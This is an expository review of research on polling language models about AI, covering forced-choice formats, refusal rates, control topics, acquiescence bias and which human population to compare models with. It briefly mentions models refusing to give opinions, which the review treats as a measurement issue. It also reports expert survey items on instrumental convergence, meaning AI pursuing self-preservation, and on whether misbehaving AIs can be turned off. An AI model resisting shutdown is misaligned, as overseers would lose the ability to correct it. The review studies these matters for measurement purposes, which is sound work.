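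One study tested how well four increasingly forceful instructions made models choose an option. The mildest told the model to answer only with an option's label, and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly ever complied with any of them, while GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 80% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job. If a study used only one of these instructions, its choice would therefore affect which models it left out.

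Röttger and colleagues then had two models write free text, such as a blog post giving their opinion on a proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. A Mistral model did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, so the multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement whatever the proposition was.

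The free-text prompts still included an instruction to take a clear stance, so this part of the study shows the effect of changing the answer format, not of removing the pressure to choose. It also tested only two models, both now old.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measured the stance of texts that models wrote on request, rather than asking the models for their opinions. It combined 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Eight models responded to a sample of these requests. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, also sorted all the texts, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate category for refusals. Texts that mostly took one side but briefly mentioned the other counted as "mostly" favourable or unfavourable, not as non-answers.

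Refusals almost disappeared. When the request described the issue neutrally, only one of the eight models refused most requests on any issue, and it did so on just one. GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 69 of those 180 the position was neutral or ambivalent.

The issues included AI regulation and "the societal impact of AI". The second was among the five on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral, along with the ethics of abortion and the impact of social media. This model would probably look undecided about AI in a poll too, but it had addressed the subject in many texts, usually giving both sides or a neutral description.

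Coding free text introduces errors of its own. The model that classified texts in *IssueBench* rarely confused favourable with unfavourable ones, but it often confused "only" favourable or unfavourable with "mostly" so. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders of the same replies and suggests that they weighted parts of the grading instructions differently. Researchers should therefore have people check a sample of the grades and report how often the grader was wrong.

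### Whether forced answers predict what users see

The best argument for forced choice is that it makes large comparisons practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the method for this reason, but acknowledges that it doesn't capture open-ended reasoning. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way across many political tests.

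Agreement between similar tests doesn't show that the results carry over to other formats. In Hung's study, models' forced choices between outcomes correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with their predictions of those choices, but not with their responses in a format where they gave up points to avoid an outcome (0.01). Those questions were about the models' own preferences, so the figures may differ for opinions about AI in general.

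A forced answer predicts well what users see when they also restrict the model's choices, for example by asking for a one-word verdict on whether AI is good for society. It predicts essays and advice less well. Trabelsi and colleagues asked models open-ended questions about investments, study, careers and startups, and found that AI appeared in most lists of recommendations, usually in first place. A model could write balanced essays about AI's effect on society and still recommend AI to most people who ask what to study.

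### Why developers train models to withhold opinions

Developers intend some of the behaviour that makes models hard to poll. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) uses a request to debate politics to illustrate why a model needs default instructions. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

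OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that people will use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. Its test for political bias penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own and for refusing, without a valid reason, to discuss politics. A model that does well on this test will therefore tend to discuss a question without choosing an answer, which is the kind of reply that is hardest to count in a poll.

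Anthropic has standing instructions for Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, according to Fortune (2025). A poll question solicits an opinion, so the reported instruction doesn't by itself require Claude to refuse one. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic's test of even-handedness also measures how often a model refuses.

These are defaults, and businesses that build products on a model can change some of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says these businesses can turn off the default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example in an app for practising debates. It also says that when there is no system prompt, Claude is probably being tested or accessed directly by a developer, and that Claude's most important defaults are those it shows when a system prompt exists but doesn't cover the matter. Many polls,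 including the one by Wightman and colleagues, use no system prompt, so they don't measure those defaults.

These policies also make a neutral answer hard to interpret. The model may have given it only because it was trained to withhold opinions, in which case the answer doesn't show what the model would have said without that training. It is also unclear how far the policies apply to questions about AI, since the example subjects OpenAI gives for its bias test are energy, immigration, gender roles and parenting.

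### Whether refusing to discuss AI is itself a finding

A model's refusal rate on AI questions means little without its refusal rate on a control topic, such as abortion, measured by the same procedure. Hung asked only about outcomes for the models themselves, so Claude's 18% refusal rate doesn't show whether Claude is especially reluctant to discuss those outcomes or equally reluctant to discuss other topics.

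The control topics should be about as controversial as AI, because models refuse more on controversial questions, and the questions should use the same format and answer options. Genetic engineering and social media might be suitable. If a model refuses 60% of the time on all three subjects, its refusals probably reflect general caution. If it refuses 60% of the time on AI and 10% on the others, something about AI is causing the difference. The developer may have trained it to be careful about its own industry, or the word "AI" may prompt the "as an AI" disclaimer. Asking about a specific AI technology without using the word "AI" would help separate these explanations.

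Refusing less often on AI questions would also be a finding. If the model in the example refused only 10% of the time on AI and still gave three positive answers for every negative one, users would get a positive answer about 68 times in 100 instead of 30. A researcher who dropped the refusals would report 75% positive in both cases and miss the difference.

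## What have studies that polled models about AI found?

Few studies seem to have polled language models about AI, and their results are mixed. In one, models were more hopeful about advanced AI than people were. In another, models put the chance of AI wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity at about 10%, twice the median estimate among AI researchers but well below their mean. In a third, models sided with AI in every answer, but they were just as unanimous on an unrelated question, agreeing that golf is a sport. There is some evidence that models answer more favourably than people, but much less evidence that this is specific to AI.

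### A survey about artificial general intelligence

In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) made the most direct comparison between models and people. They wrote 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. The subjects included excitement, trust, jobs, healthcare, privacy and misuse, and each question had answers numbered 1 to 5. Seven models answered all the questions in three rounds between 29 December 2023 and 1 January 2024. Three groups of people then filled in the questionnaire online.

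The study appeared in the journal Humanities and Social Sciences Communications in April 2026, according to *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a first-person account of the project. By then all seven models were long out of date, so the results describe an early generation of chatbots.

| Respondent | Average score, 1 to 5 | Published percentage | Position between 1 and 5 (%) |
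| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 4.12 | 82.4 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 82.2 | 78 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.96 | 79.2 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.78 | 75.6 | 70 |
| PPLX-70B | 3.55 | 71.0 | 64 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.52 | 70.4 | 63 |
| Bard | 3.32 | 66.4 | 58 |
| Futurist community (71 people) | 3.09 | 61.8 | 52 |
| First university network (134 people) | 3.07 | 61.4 | 52 |
| Second university network (132 people) | 2.75 | 55.0 | 44 |
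| Neutral answer to every question | 3.00 | 60.0 | 50 |

The models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97, and even the least favourable model scored higher than the most favourable group of people. The published percentages are misleading because Bojić and colleagues divided each score by 5, although the lowest possible answer is 1, not 0. A respondent who answered every question neutrally would get 60%, so the human average of 59.4% looks mildly favourable when it is slightly below neutral. The last column corrects this by measuring how far each score lies between 1 and 5.

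The human average of 2.97 is not a good estimate of what any public thinks. All the respondents were volunteers. Two of the three groups came from university networks in Serbia, where the most common age group was 18 to 24. The third came from an international community of futurists, in which Serbia was also the most common country. The average weights the three groups equally, so the 71 futurists count as much as the 134 people in the largest group. The second university group, which was mostly women, scored about 0.3 points lower than the other two groups, so a different mix of volunteers could have considerably changed the 0.80-point gap between people and models.

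Another difference is that the models answered in English, while people answered a Serbian translation of the questionnaire, so part of the gap could come from the translation.

The researchers also don't say in their preprint whether they reversed the scores of questions where a high answer could mean more concern, such as questions about misuse. They treat a high average as positive, so without that step, a model that gave high answers to everything would look enthusiastic about AGI.

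The models' answers changed between rounds, most of all for PPLX-70B, whose total differed by 16 points out of 195, or about 0.4 points per question. This is half the gap between models and people, but it is enough to change the models' ranking. For instance, PPLX-70B is a retrained version of Llama-2-70B and scored about 0.4 points lower than it. The retraining may have made it less favourable to AGI, or the difference may be noise.

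Bojić and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have scored highest because its developer, OpenAI, has a stake in AGI. They contrast it with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model that scored 3.52. But Mixtral is built from eight copies of Mistral-7B, which scored almost the same as GPT-4, and Google's Bard scored lowest. According to the account of the project, a student remarked that commercial models seemed more favourable than open ones, but the three chatbots from OpenAI and Google averaged 3.74, while the other four models, all based on openly available ones, averaged 3.79. The study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation, according to the same account.

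### Models' estimates of the risk of extinction

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* covers far more models and a much narrower question. On 6 November 2026, its author, Julian Kauk, gave 241 models from 33 developers a question about extinction, worded exactly as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a question before replying. The answers cost about $35 in total.

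The models rarely refused to answer. Of the 3,330 requests, 97% produced a usable answer, and most of the failures were technical. At most 40 replies, or about 1%, could have been refusals. Asking for a number in a fixed format may have reduced refusals, as may asking for an estimate rather than an opinion.

| Measure | Models | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of respondents | 241 | 1,321 |
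| Median probability | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean probability | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Models can seem more worried than researchers, less worried or about as worried, depending on which measure is reported. The models' median estimate of the risk was 10.0%, twice the researchers' median, but their mean was more than a third lower because almost no models gave the very high probabilities that pull up the researchers' mean. Given that median, roughly half of the models, or possibly more, put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% of the researchers.

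The clearest difference is that models disagree with each other less than researchers do. Some researchers think extinction is practically impossible and others put its probability at 50%, but hardly any models give either answer. Kauk points out that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Someone who compares four chatbots' answers will probably get about 10% each time and could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

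The comparison slightly exaggerates the models' agreement. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation, while each researcher answered once. The study's reliability figures suggest that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers'. The 241 models are also less independent than 241 people, because many are versions of one another and companies train them on much of the same text.

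### How the estimates vary between models

More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough indicator of capability and found that a typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. The higher estimates might reflect better reasons for concern, or just greater familiarity with the literature on AI risk. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because expensive models differ from cheap ones in many ways.

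Newer models did not give clearly higher or lower estimates than older ones, but they agreed more with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later. Chinese models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, enough to turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%, but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak.

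The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret, because 168 of the models answered at more than one reasoning setting and can be compared with themselves. More reasoning hardly changed their best estimate, so the 10% is not just a first guess that models abandon when they reason for longer. Compared with medium reasoning, the top of their 90% confidence interval was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower without reasoning.

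Kauk considers whether models are beginning to understand their own capabilities, but the study doesn't show that they are. Higher estimates from more capable models would fit this idea, as would the wider ranges that newer models give. Shared training data could explain the growing agreement among models just as well.

A single answer is a poor basis for comparing models. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences rather than chance, was 0.54 for single answers, so nearly half of the variation between them was noise. It was 0.85 for averages of five answers. The models were more consistent about the cause of a catastrophe. Given four options, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. They almost never chose organisational failures or malicious use.

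All of this rests on one English prompt, although the survey's own variants of the question drew somewhat different answers from researchers.

Kauk asked the models the survey question but added a list of the four possible causes to the same message, with examples such as bioterrorism and AI systems that only appear to be under control. These examples could have raised the models' estimates by making a catastrophe more concrete.

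### Whether models are repeating published polls

The researchers' answers were published long before Kauk polled the models, so many of the models may well have been trained on them. This would be a form of contamination, which means that a model's training data includes the answers to a test it is later given.

There is some direct evidence that polls influence models' answers. In 18% of answers, the model's explanation contained a word such as "survey", "experts" or "researchers". Polls may influence more answers than that, because a model can pick up a figure in training without mentioning its source, and Kauk didn't analyse the longer reasoning that some models write before answering. The share could also be lower, since an explanation might mention researchers without relying on any poll.

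The models' answer of 10% is neither the survey's median nor its mean, so they were not simply repeating its main result. They may have blended many published estimates, some much higher and some much lower. Training that rewarded moderate answers might also have favored 10%, a round number that sounds neither dismissive nor alarmist.

Testing only models trained before the 2023 results came out wouldn't settle the matter, because earlier rounds of the survey had similar figures. A better test would compare each model's own estimate with its forecast of the researchers' median. If models with higher forecasts also gave higher estimates of their own, those estimates would probably reflect expert opinion learned in training. Kauk suggests a more demanding test, withholding published estimates from training to see whether the 10% estimate persists.

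Models' answers can still be useful when their training data is contaminated with poll results. People also form opinions by reading surveys, and users who ask a chatbot about extinction will get its answer regardless of where the answer came from. But if 241 models have all learned from the same few polls, their agreement is almost no additional evidence about the risk of extinction.

The estimate also doesn't show whether a model is for or against AI. Like many of the researchers, a model could be hopeful overall, scoring 4 out of 5 on the AGI questions, and put the risk of extinction at 10% without contradicting itself.

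### Why a poll about AI needs control topics

The strongest-looking evidence that models lean in favour of AI comes from a study that was not mainly about AI. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how easily arguments change models' positions on 107 debates from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. It first asked about each debate without supplying any arguments, which works as a poll. The models had to choose between two positions, for example that AI is or is not beneficial for society. The study used six versions of the prompt, half with the favourable position first, and repeated each version 15 times.

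Five models answered the full set of questions: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Llama 3.1. Each chose the position that AI is beneficial in all 90 of its answers about AI. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time, but it never refused on AI.

The result looks less impressive because the same models were 100% "pro" on ten other issues, including golf, Pokémon Go, vaping, obesity and climate change. The researchers classed 21 topics as "unanimous and consistent", meaning that nearly all answers from all five models fell on one side. The models were "pro" on 19 of those topics.

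A "pro" answer takes the affirmative side of the question on Britannica's website, which does not always mean approving of something. The question about golf was whether it is a sport, so the results on golf and AI do not show the same enthusiasm. But they do suggest that models may favour the affirmative side whatever the subject. Each of the five models gave more "pro" than "con" answers on most issues, from 58% of issues for Gemini to 79% for the smaller Llama model.

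This habit can't explain all the results, because the models rejected book bans and pit bull bans every time and opposed the death penalty in 82% of answers. They were unanimously "pro" on fewer than one in five issues, so AI still stands out from most of the list. But the AI results alone would not show that this degree of unanimity is fairly common.

Having only two options also makes a weak preference look absolute, because a model that slightly favours the view that AI is beneficial may choose it every time. When *IssueBench* had models write texts instead, GPT-4o-mini was more consistently neutral on the societal impact of AI than on almost any other issue. That was a different model, but the contrast suggests that much of the 100% could come from the format. The two-option study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show a gap from the public.

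### How to subtract a general habit of approval

If researchers have answers from both the model and people on several control topics, they can estimate how much of a gap is particular to AI. They take the gap on AI and subtract the average gap on the control topics:

$$\text{excess} = (m_{\text{AI}}-h_{\text{AI}})-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k-h_k)$$

Here $m$ is the percentage of the model's answers that are favourable, $h$ is the percentage of people who answer favourably, and $K$ is the number of control topics. The figures below are invented.

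| Topic | Model favourable (%) | Public favourable (%) | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Genetic engineering | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Social media | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The gap is 40 points on AI and averages 32.5 points on the two control topics, so only 7.5 points are specific to AI. The rest could come from a general tendency to approve of things, or at least of technology. A researcher who asked only about AI would report the full 40 points without being able to separate the two.

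The result depends on the choice of control topics. With genetic engineering alone, the excess would be 10 points, and with social media alone, it would be 5. Researchers should therefore use more than two topics and choose them before seeing the answers. Topics close to AI are best for distinguishing a liking for AI from a liking for technology in general. Trabelsi and colleagues used this approach outside opinion polling, comparing models' estimates for AI degree programmes with those for other computing programmes.

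Subtracting a model's score on one topic from its score on another fails when answers reach the end of the scale. A model that is 100% favourable on both AI and vaping may favour AI much more strongly, but the difference between its scores would be zero. A scale with five or seven options leaves more room for differences. Bojić and colleagues would also have needed questions on other topics, because they asked only about AGI. Their models might have outscored the same volunteers on nuclear power or space travel too, in which case the 0.80-point gap would have little to do with AI.

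### Agreement and the wish to look good

Pollsters know that people tend to agree with a statement whatever it claims, a bias called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect in people. If models had the same tendency, a questionnaire full of hopeful statements about AI would make them look hopeful.

Researchers can correct for a model's habit of agreeing by also asking about the reverse of each statement. Suppose a model agrees with "AI will do more good than harm" on 80% of runs and with "AI will do more harm than good" on 40%. These rates add up to 120%, but consistent answers would add up to 100%. If the habit of agreeing raises both rates equally, it adds 10 points to each, and without it the model would agree with "more good" on 70% of runs.

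The correction has to work in both directions, because models may say "no" too often as well as "yes". Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then in several yes-or-no forms. In English, GPT-4o picked the first option on 63% of 3,394 questions, but when asked whether that option was correct, it said yes on only 37%. The other four models also moved towards "no" in English, but there was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

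Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the study's counts also allow other explanations. When GPT-4o was asked whether it *disagreed* that the first option was correct, consistent answers would have been "no" 63% of the time, but it said "no" only 43% of the time. The other models also said "no" less often than consistent answers would require. The models may tend to reject whatever the question proposes, or they may have favoured the first option in the original format because it came first. Either habit would make a model look less hopeful about AI than it is when a survey uses hopeful statements.

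A second habit is socially desirable answering, or giving answers that make a good impression, as when people overstate how often they vote. Developers train models on judgments of which answers are better, and this could have a similar effect even though models have no reputation to protect. It is hard to predict which way it would push answers about AI, because a cheerful, helpful tone favours optimism and a responsible one favours warnings.

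One way around this is to avoid asking for an opinion. In an early informal experiment of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored job applicants' CVs that listed publications on AI governance. Rewriting the titles to sound favourable to AI, for instance by replacing "AI misuse" with "AI overregulation", made no clear difference to the scores, and neither did adding an explicit statement for or against AI at the top of the CV. This is weak evidence that the models were neutral toward AI, since a model that favours AI could still score candidates without regard to their views on it.

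### Whether models trust algorithms more than people

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared models' stated trust in algorithms with their choices. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as piloting a plane and recommending music. Each reply rated both, so a tendency to rate highly would raise both scores and largely cancel out in the difference between them.

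All eight models gave the human expert higher trust ratings than the algorithm on average, by 5 to 31 points, and five did so on every task. In an earlier study, people similarly trusted human experts more on 77% of the tasks. The models' trust in the algorithm fell further when the researchers described it as an "LLM agent", meaning a system built on a language model. If models favoured their own kind, one would expect trust to rise with that description.

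The models behaved differently when they had to bet. For six of the tasks, Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always backed the better one would have chosen the algorithm half of the time. On predicting students' performance and criminal reoffending, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. When the researchers described both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no such preference, so the labels probably caused it.

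The two experiments differ both in whether the model states an opinion or makes a choice and in the information the models had. They had no information about performance when they gave ratings, but a lot when they placed bets. The models may rely on common attitudes when rating and on some idea that algorithms are good with numbers when betting. "Algorithm" also doesn't mean the same thing as "AI", and readers may picture anything from a simple formula to a chatbot.

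Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5 and newer Llama and Claude models. The average difference in stated trust was close to zero, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before. The newer models were also better at betting on the more accurate predictor, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was barely statistically significant. A researcher relying on the 2024 ratings would have wrongly described these newer models as distrustful of algorithms.

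### Questions that researchers have hardly asked

In their review of earlier work on bias towards AI, Trabelsi and colleagues mentioned only one survey-based comparison of models with people, by Bojić and colleagues. Polls of models about AI regulation are also hard to find, though polls of people on the subject are common. *IssueBench* included AI regulation, but only as a topic for models to write about.

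None of the four main studies here asked a model Pew's question about excitement and concern. Only Bojić and colleagues ran their own survey of people, and their respondents were volunteers. Comparing models' answers with the public's would not cost much, since Pew publishes its questions and results. At the price Kauk paid, asking 241 models one question about AI and one about each of three control topics, in ten wordings each, would cost about $1,400.

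## With which population should a model be compared?

Suppose researchers repeatedly ask a model what effect AI will have on the United States over the next 20 years, and 40% of its answers are positive. That is 23 percentage points above the American public, 17% of whom expected a positive effect when Pew asked them in 2024, and 16 points below the AI experts Pew surveyed, at 56%. Whether the model looks optimistic or pessimistic depends on which population researchers compare it with, and they could choose others besides these two.

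The table compares the same 40% with groups from the surveys by McClain and colleagues and from Forecasting Research's panel.

| Reference population | Expect a positive effect (%) | A model at 40% is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2024 | 17 | 23 points above |
| Female AI experts, 2024 | 36 | 4 points above |
| Forecasting panel's public, 2026 | 42.0 | 2 points below |
| All AI experts, 2024 | 56 | 16 points below |
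| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | 57.5 | 17.5 points below |
| Male AI experts, 2024 | 63 | 23 points below |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 69.8 | 29.8 points below |

Even the two groups that count as "the public" give opposite results, although the panel's public is probably the less typical of the two.

### Adults of one country or of the whole world

The adults of one country are the easiest group to measure well, because pollsters can draw a random sample of them. They also live under the same laws and share a job market. They are the obvious comparison for a government that wants to know whether a chatbot in its schools presents AI more favorably than its citizens see it.

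The main objection to comparing a model with the American public is that many people have little experience with AI. In August 2024, only 33% of American adults had ever used a chatbot, and 16% weren't sure what effect AI would have on the country. A model that closely matched their answers would partly be reproducing first impressions. This matters less for questions about feelings, such as Pew's item on excitement and concern, because people don't need expertise to know whether they are worried.

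Reporting the gap between a model and each country's public is more informative than comparing the model with the world's adults as a whole. One could argue for the global comparison because companies offer the same model in many countries, but the result depends on how the researcher weights them. Equal weights make Iceland matter as much as India, while weighting by population makes India and China about a third of the total. A global average can also hide large gaps. If 20% of people were hopeful in half of the countries and 60% in the other half, a model at 40% would match the equally weighted average but be 20 points away from every country.

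### Users and people affected by AI

A developer may reasonably want to know how far a model's answers are from what its users think, since users are the people who receive those answers. But comparing the model only with users would leave out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust AI, even though AI may still affect their jobs. The group of users also changes quickly. By February 2026, about half of American adults were using chatbots, so a comparison with users from 2024 would involve a smaller and probably more enthusiastic group.

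People whose work or rights are at stake have a different claim to be the comparison group, because they bear the consequences. A survey's overall figure may not show what they think. Among the experts in Pew's survey, for example, 50% of men but only 27% of women said that the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well.

Comparing a model with the people affected by an issue is difficult because each question affects a different group, and most of these groups are small. A national poll of 5,000 people would include only a few dozen truck drivers, too few for a useful percentage. Researchers would need a separate survey of truck drivers for questions about driverless trucks, and another of writers and illustrators for questions about training data. Like AI developers, these groups have a financial interest in the answer, which is a reason to report their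 views separately but not to leave them out.

### What AI researchers know

The usual argument for comparing models with AI researchers is that researchers know more about AI than most people do. This is more convincing for some questions than for others. A researcher who builds driving systems probably has a better idea than most people of when those systems will work in heavy rain. It is much less clear that the same researcher knows what will happen to the towns where truck drivers live, and technical knowledge doesn't settle whether that change would be good.

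Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than on how fast AI would progress. Experts strongly favoured targeted policies such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

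The choice of experts also depends on the question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes that technical AI researchers may lack the theoretical frameworks that consciousness specialists bring to the question of whether AI systems could have experiences.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise earlier surveys for treating researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked 4,260 researchers about their attitudes, and they compared some of the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Nine percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

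The two groups agreed much more about harms than about benefits. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime most often. A model's answers about harms may therefore be close to both groups' answers, but a researcher asking about benefits has to choose which group to compare the model with.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried researchers most about AI, only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Adding the categories for control of AI, advanced AI, safety and human disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%. This is consistent with the median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction in the 2023 expert survey, since someone can take that risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation. But a model that named misinformation as its main worry would look typical of researchers on that question and could still give a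 much higher or lower estimate of the chance of extinction than they do.

### Whether interest or self-selection explains experts' optimism

Many AI experts earn their living from AI, which might make them too hopeful about it. In Pew's data, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. The sample included only about 210 company experts, so this 8-point difference is barely larger than chance could produce. University experts were still 38 points more hopeful than the public, so working for a company can explain only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. But university researchers may have their own interests in AI, such as grants or the prospect of a well-paid job in industry.

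Where experts work seems to matter more when the question is about companies. About 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners, but only 4% of public respondents, would let companies train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. They suggest a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help practitioners' careers. But O'Donovan and colleagues found little difference by employer, with 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry saying that companies should need explicit permission. If self-interest explains the gap between practitioners and the public, people across the field probably share that interest.

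Self-selection is harder to rule out. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list of experts completed the survey, and 40% of those who did were students. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

Low response rates leave room for large errors, though they don't show whether the results are wrong or in which direction. If only 40% of the experts who didn't answer Pew's survey expected a positive effect, the figure for everyone on the list would be about 42% instead of 56%, and the model's 40% would nearly match it. There is no evidence that the missing experts were that much less hopeful. However, Loakman and Lin found that only 33% of the practitioners they surveyed had a favourable view, though they recruited them in other ways and asked a somewhat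 different question.

### How experts' views vary with exposure to safety arguments

Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments about catastrophic risk. Field asked participants how familiar they were with several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as preserving themselves, whatever their main goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

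The experts who knew more were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. However, the relationship was not strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

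Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. People who are already worried may also be more likely to seek it out. The few safety researchers in the survey were both familiar with the research and worried, and they may account for much of the link between familiarity and worry.

Field also had participants read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' views hardly changed, whichever text they read. This is some evidence that a single argument doesn't shift experts much, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed. A short reading also can't show what years of exposure would do.

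It seems better to show results separately for experts who know the safety literature and experts who don't. A researcher could compare models only with the first group, on the grounds that they have heard both sides. Those experts are more worried, but this might be partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that literature.

### Forecasters and elected officials

Superforecasters have a record of correct predictions, which most AI experts lack. They are a good reference population for questions that events will settle, such as how many people will work in call centres in 2030. But a good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI.

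In spring 2026, Forecasting Research asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, so both forecasts were probably too low.

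The argument from track records is even weaker for the question about AI's effect on the country. No event will settle whether the effect was "positive", because people will disagree about what to count. The 69.8% of superforecasters who expect a positive effect may be right about what will happen, but their forecasting record doesn't make them better judges of whether it is good.

Elected officials have a different kind of authority from experts, since voters chose them to weigh competing interests and set rules. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their views are a useful baseline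 for what local government might do, but a poor substitute for those of experts. Officials are also elected mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so their views on it may not match those of their voters.

### Citizens who have deliberated

One response to the public's lack of knowledge is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens. They then give these people balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and repeat the poll. The second result is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the subject properly.

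Deliberative polls avoid both handing the decision to experts and relying on first impressions. But they take much more organising than ordinary polls, so they are rare and soon out of date. The choice of briefing materials and experts can also influence the result, even when the organisers try to be fair.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses such polls to judge how chatbots influence people. It takes 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 36 come from the Meta Community Forum, a 2023 poll on AI chatbots with 393 American participants. They address matters such as whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them, which sources they should cite, and whether they may use a person's past conversations. None of the 36 is about whether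 AI is good for society.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and had each rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Each participant then talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic. The rest were a control group and talked about travel, in case simply using a chatbot changed people's views of chatbots.

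About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings of the chatbot proposals moved by an average of 1.3 points, although some of that movement is probably because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Proposals that gained support after these conversations also tended to gain support in the deliberative polls. This relationship was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the other proposals (p = 0.02). The control group showed no such relationship, but it was only a third as large, so a weak relationship would have been harder to detect.

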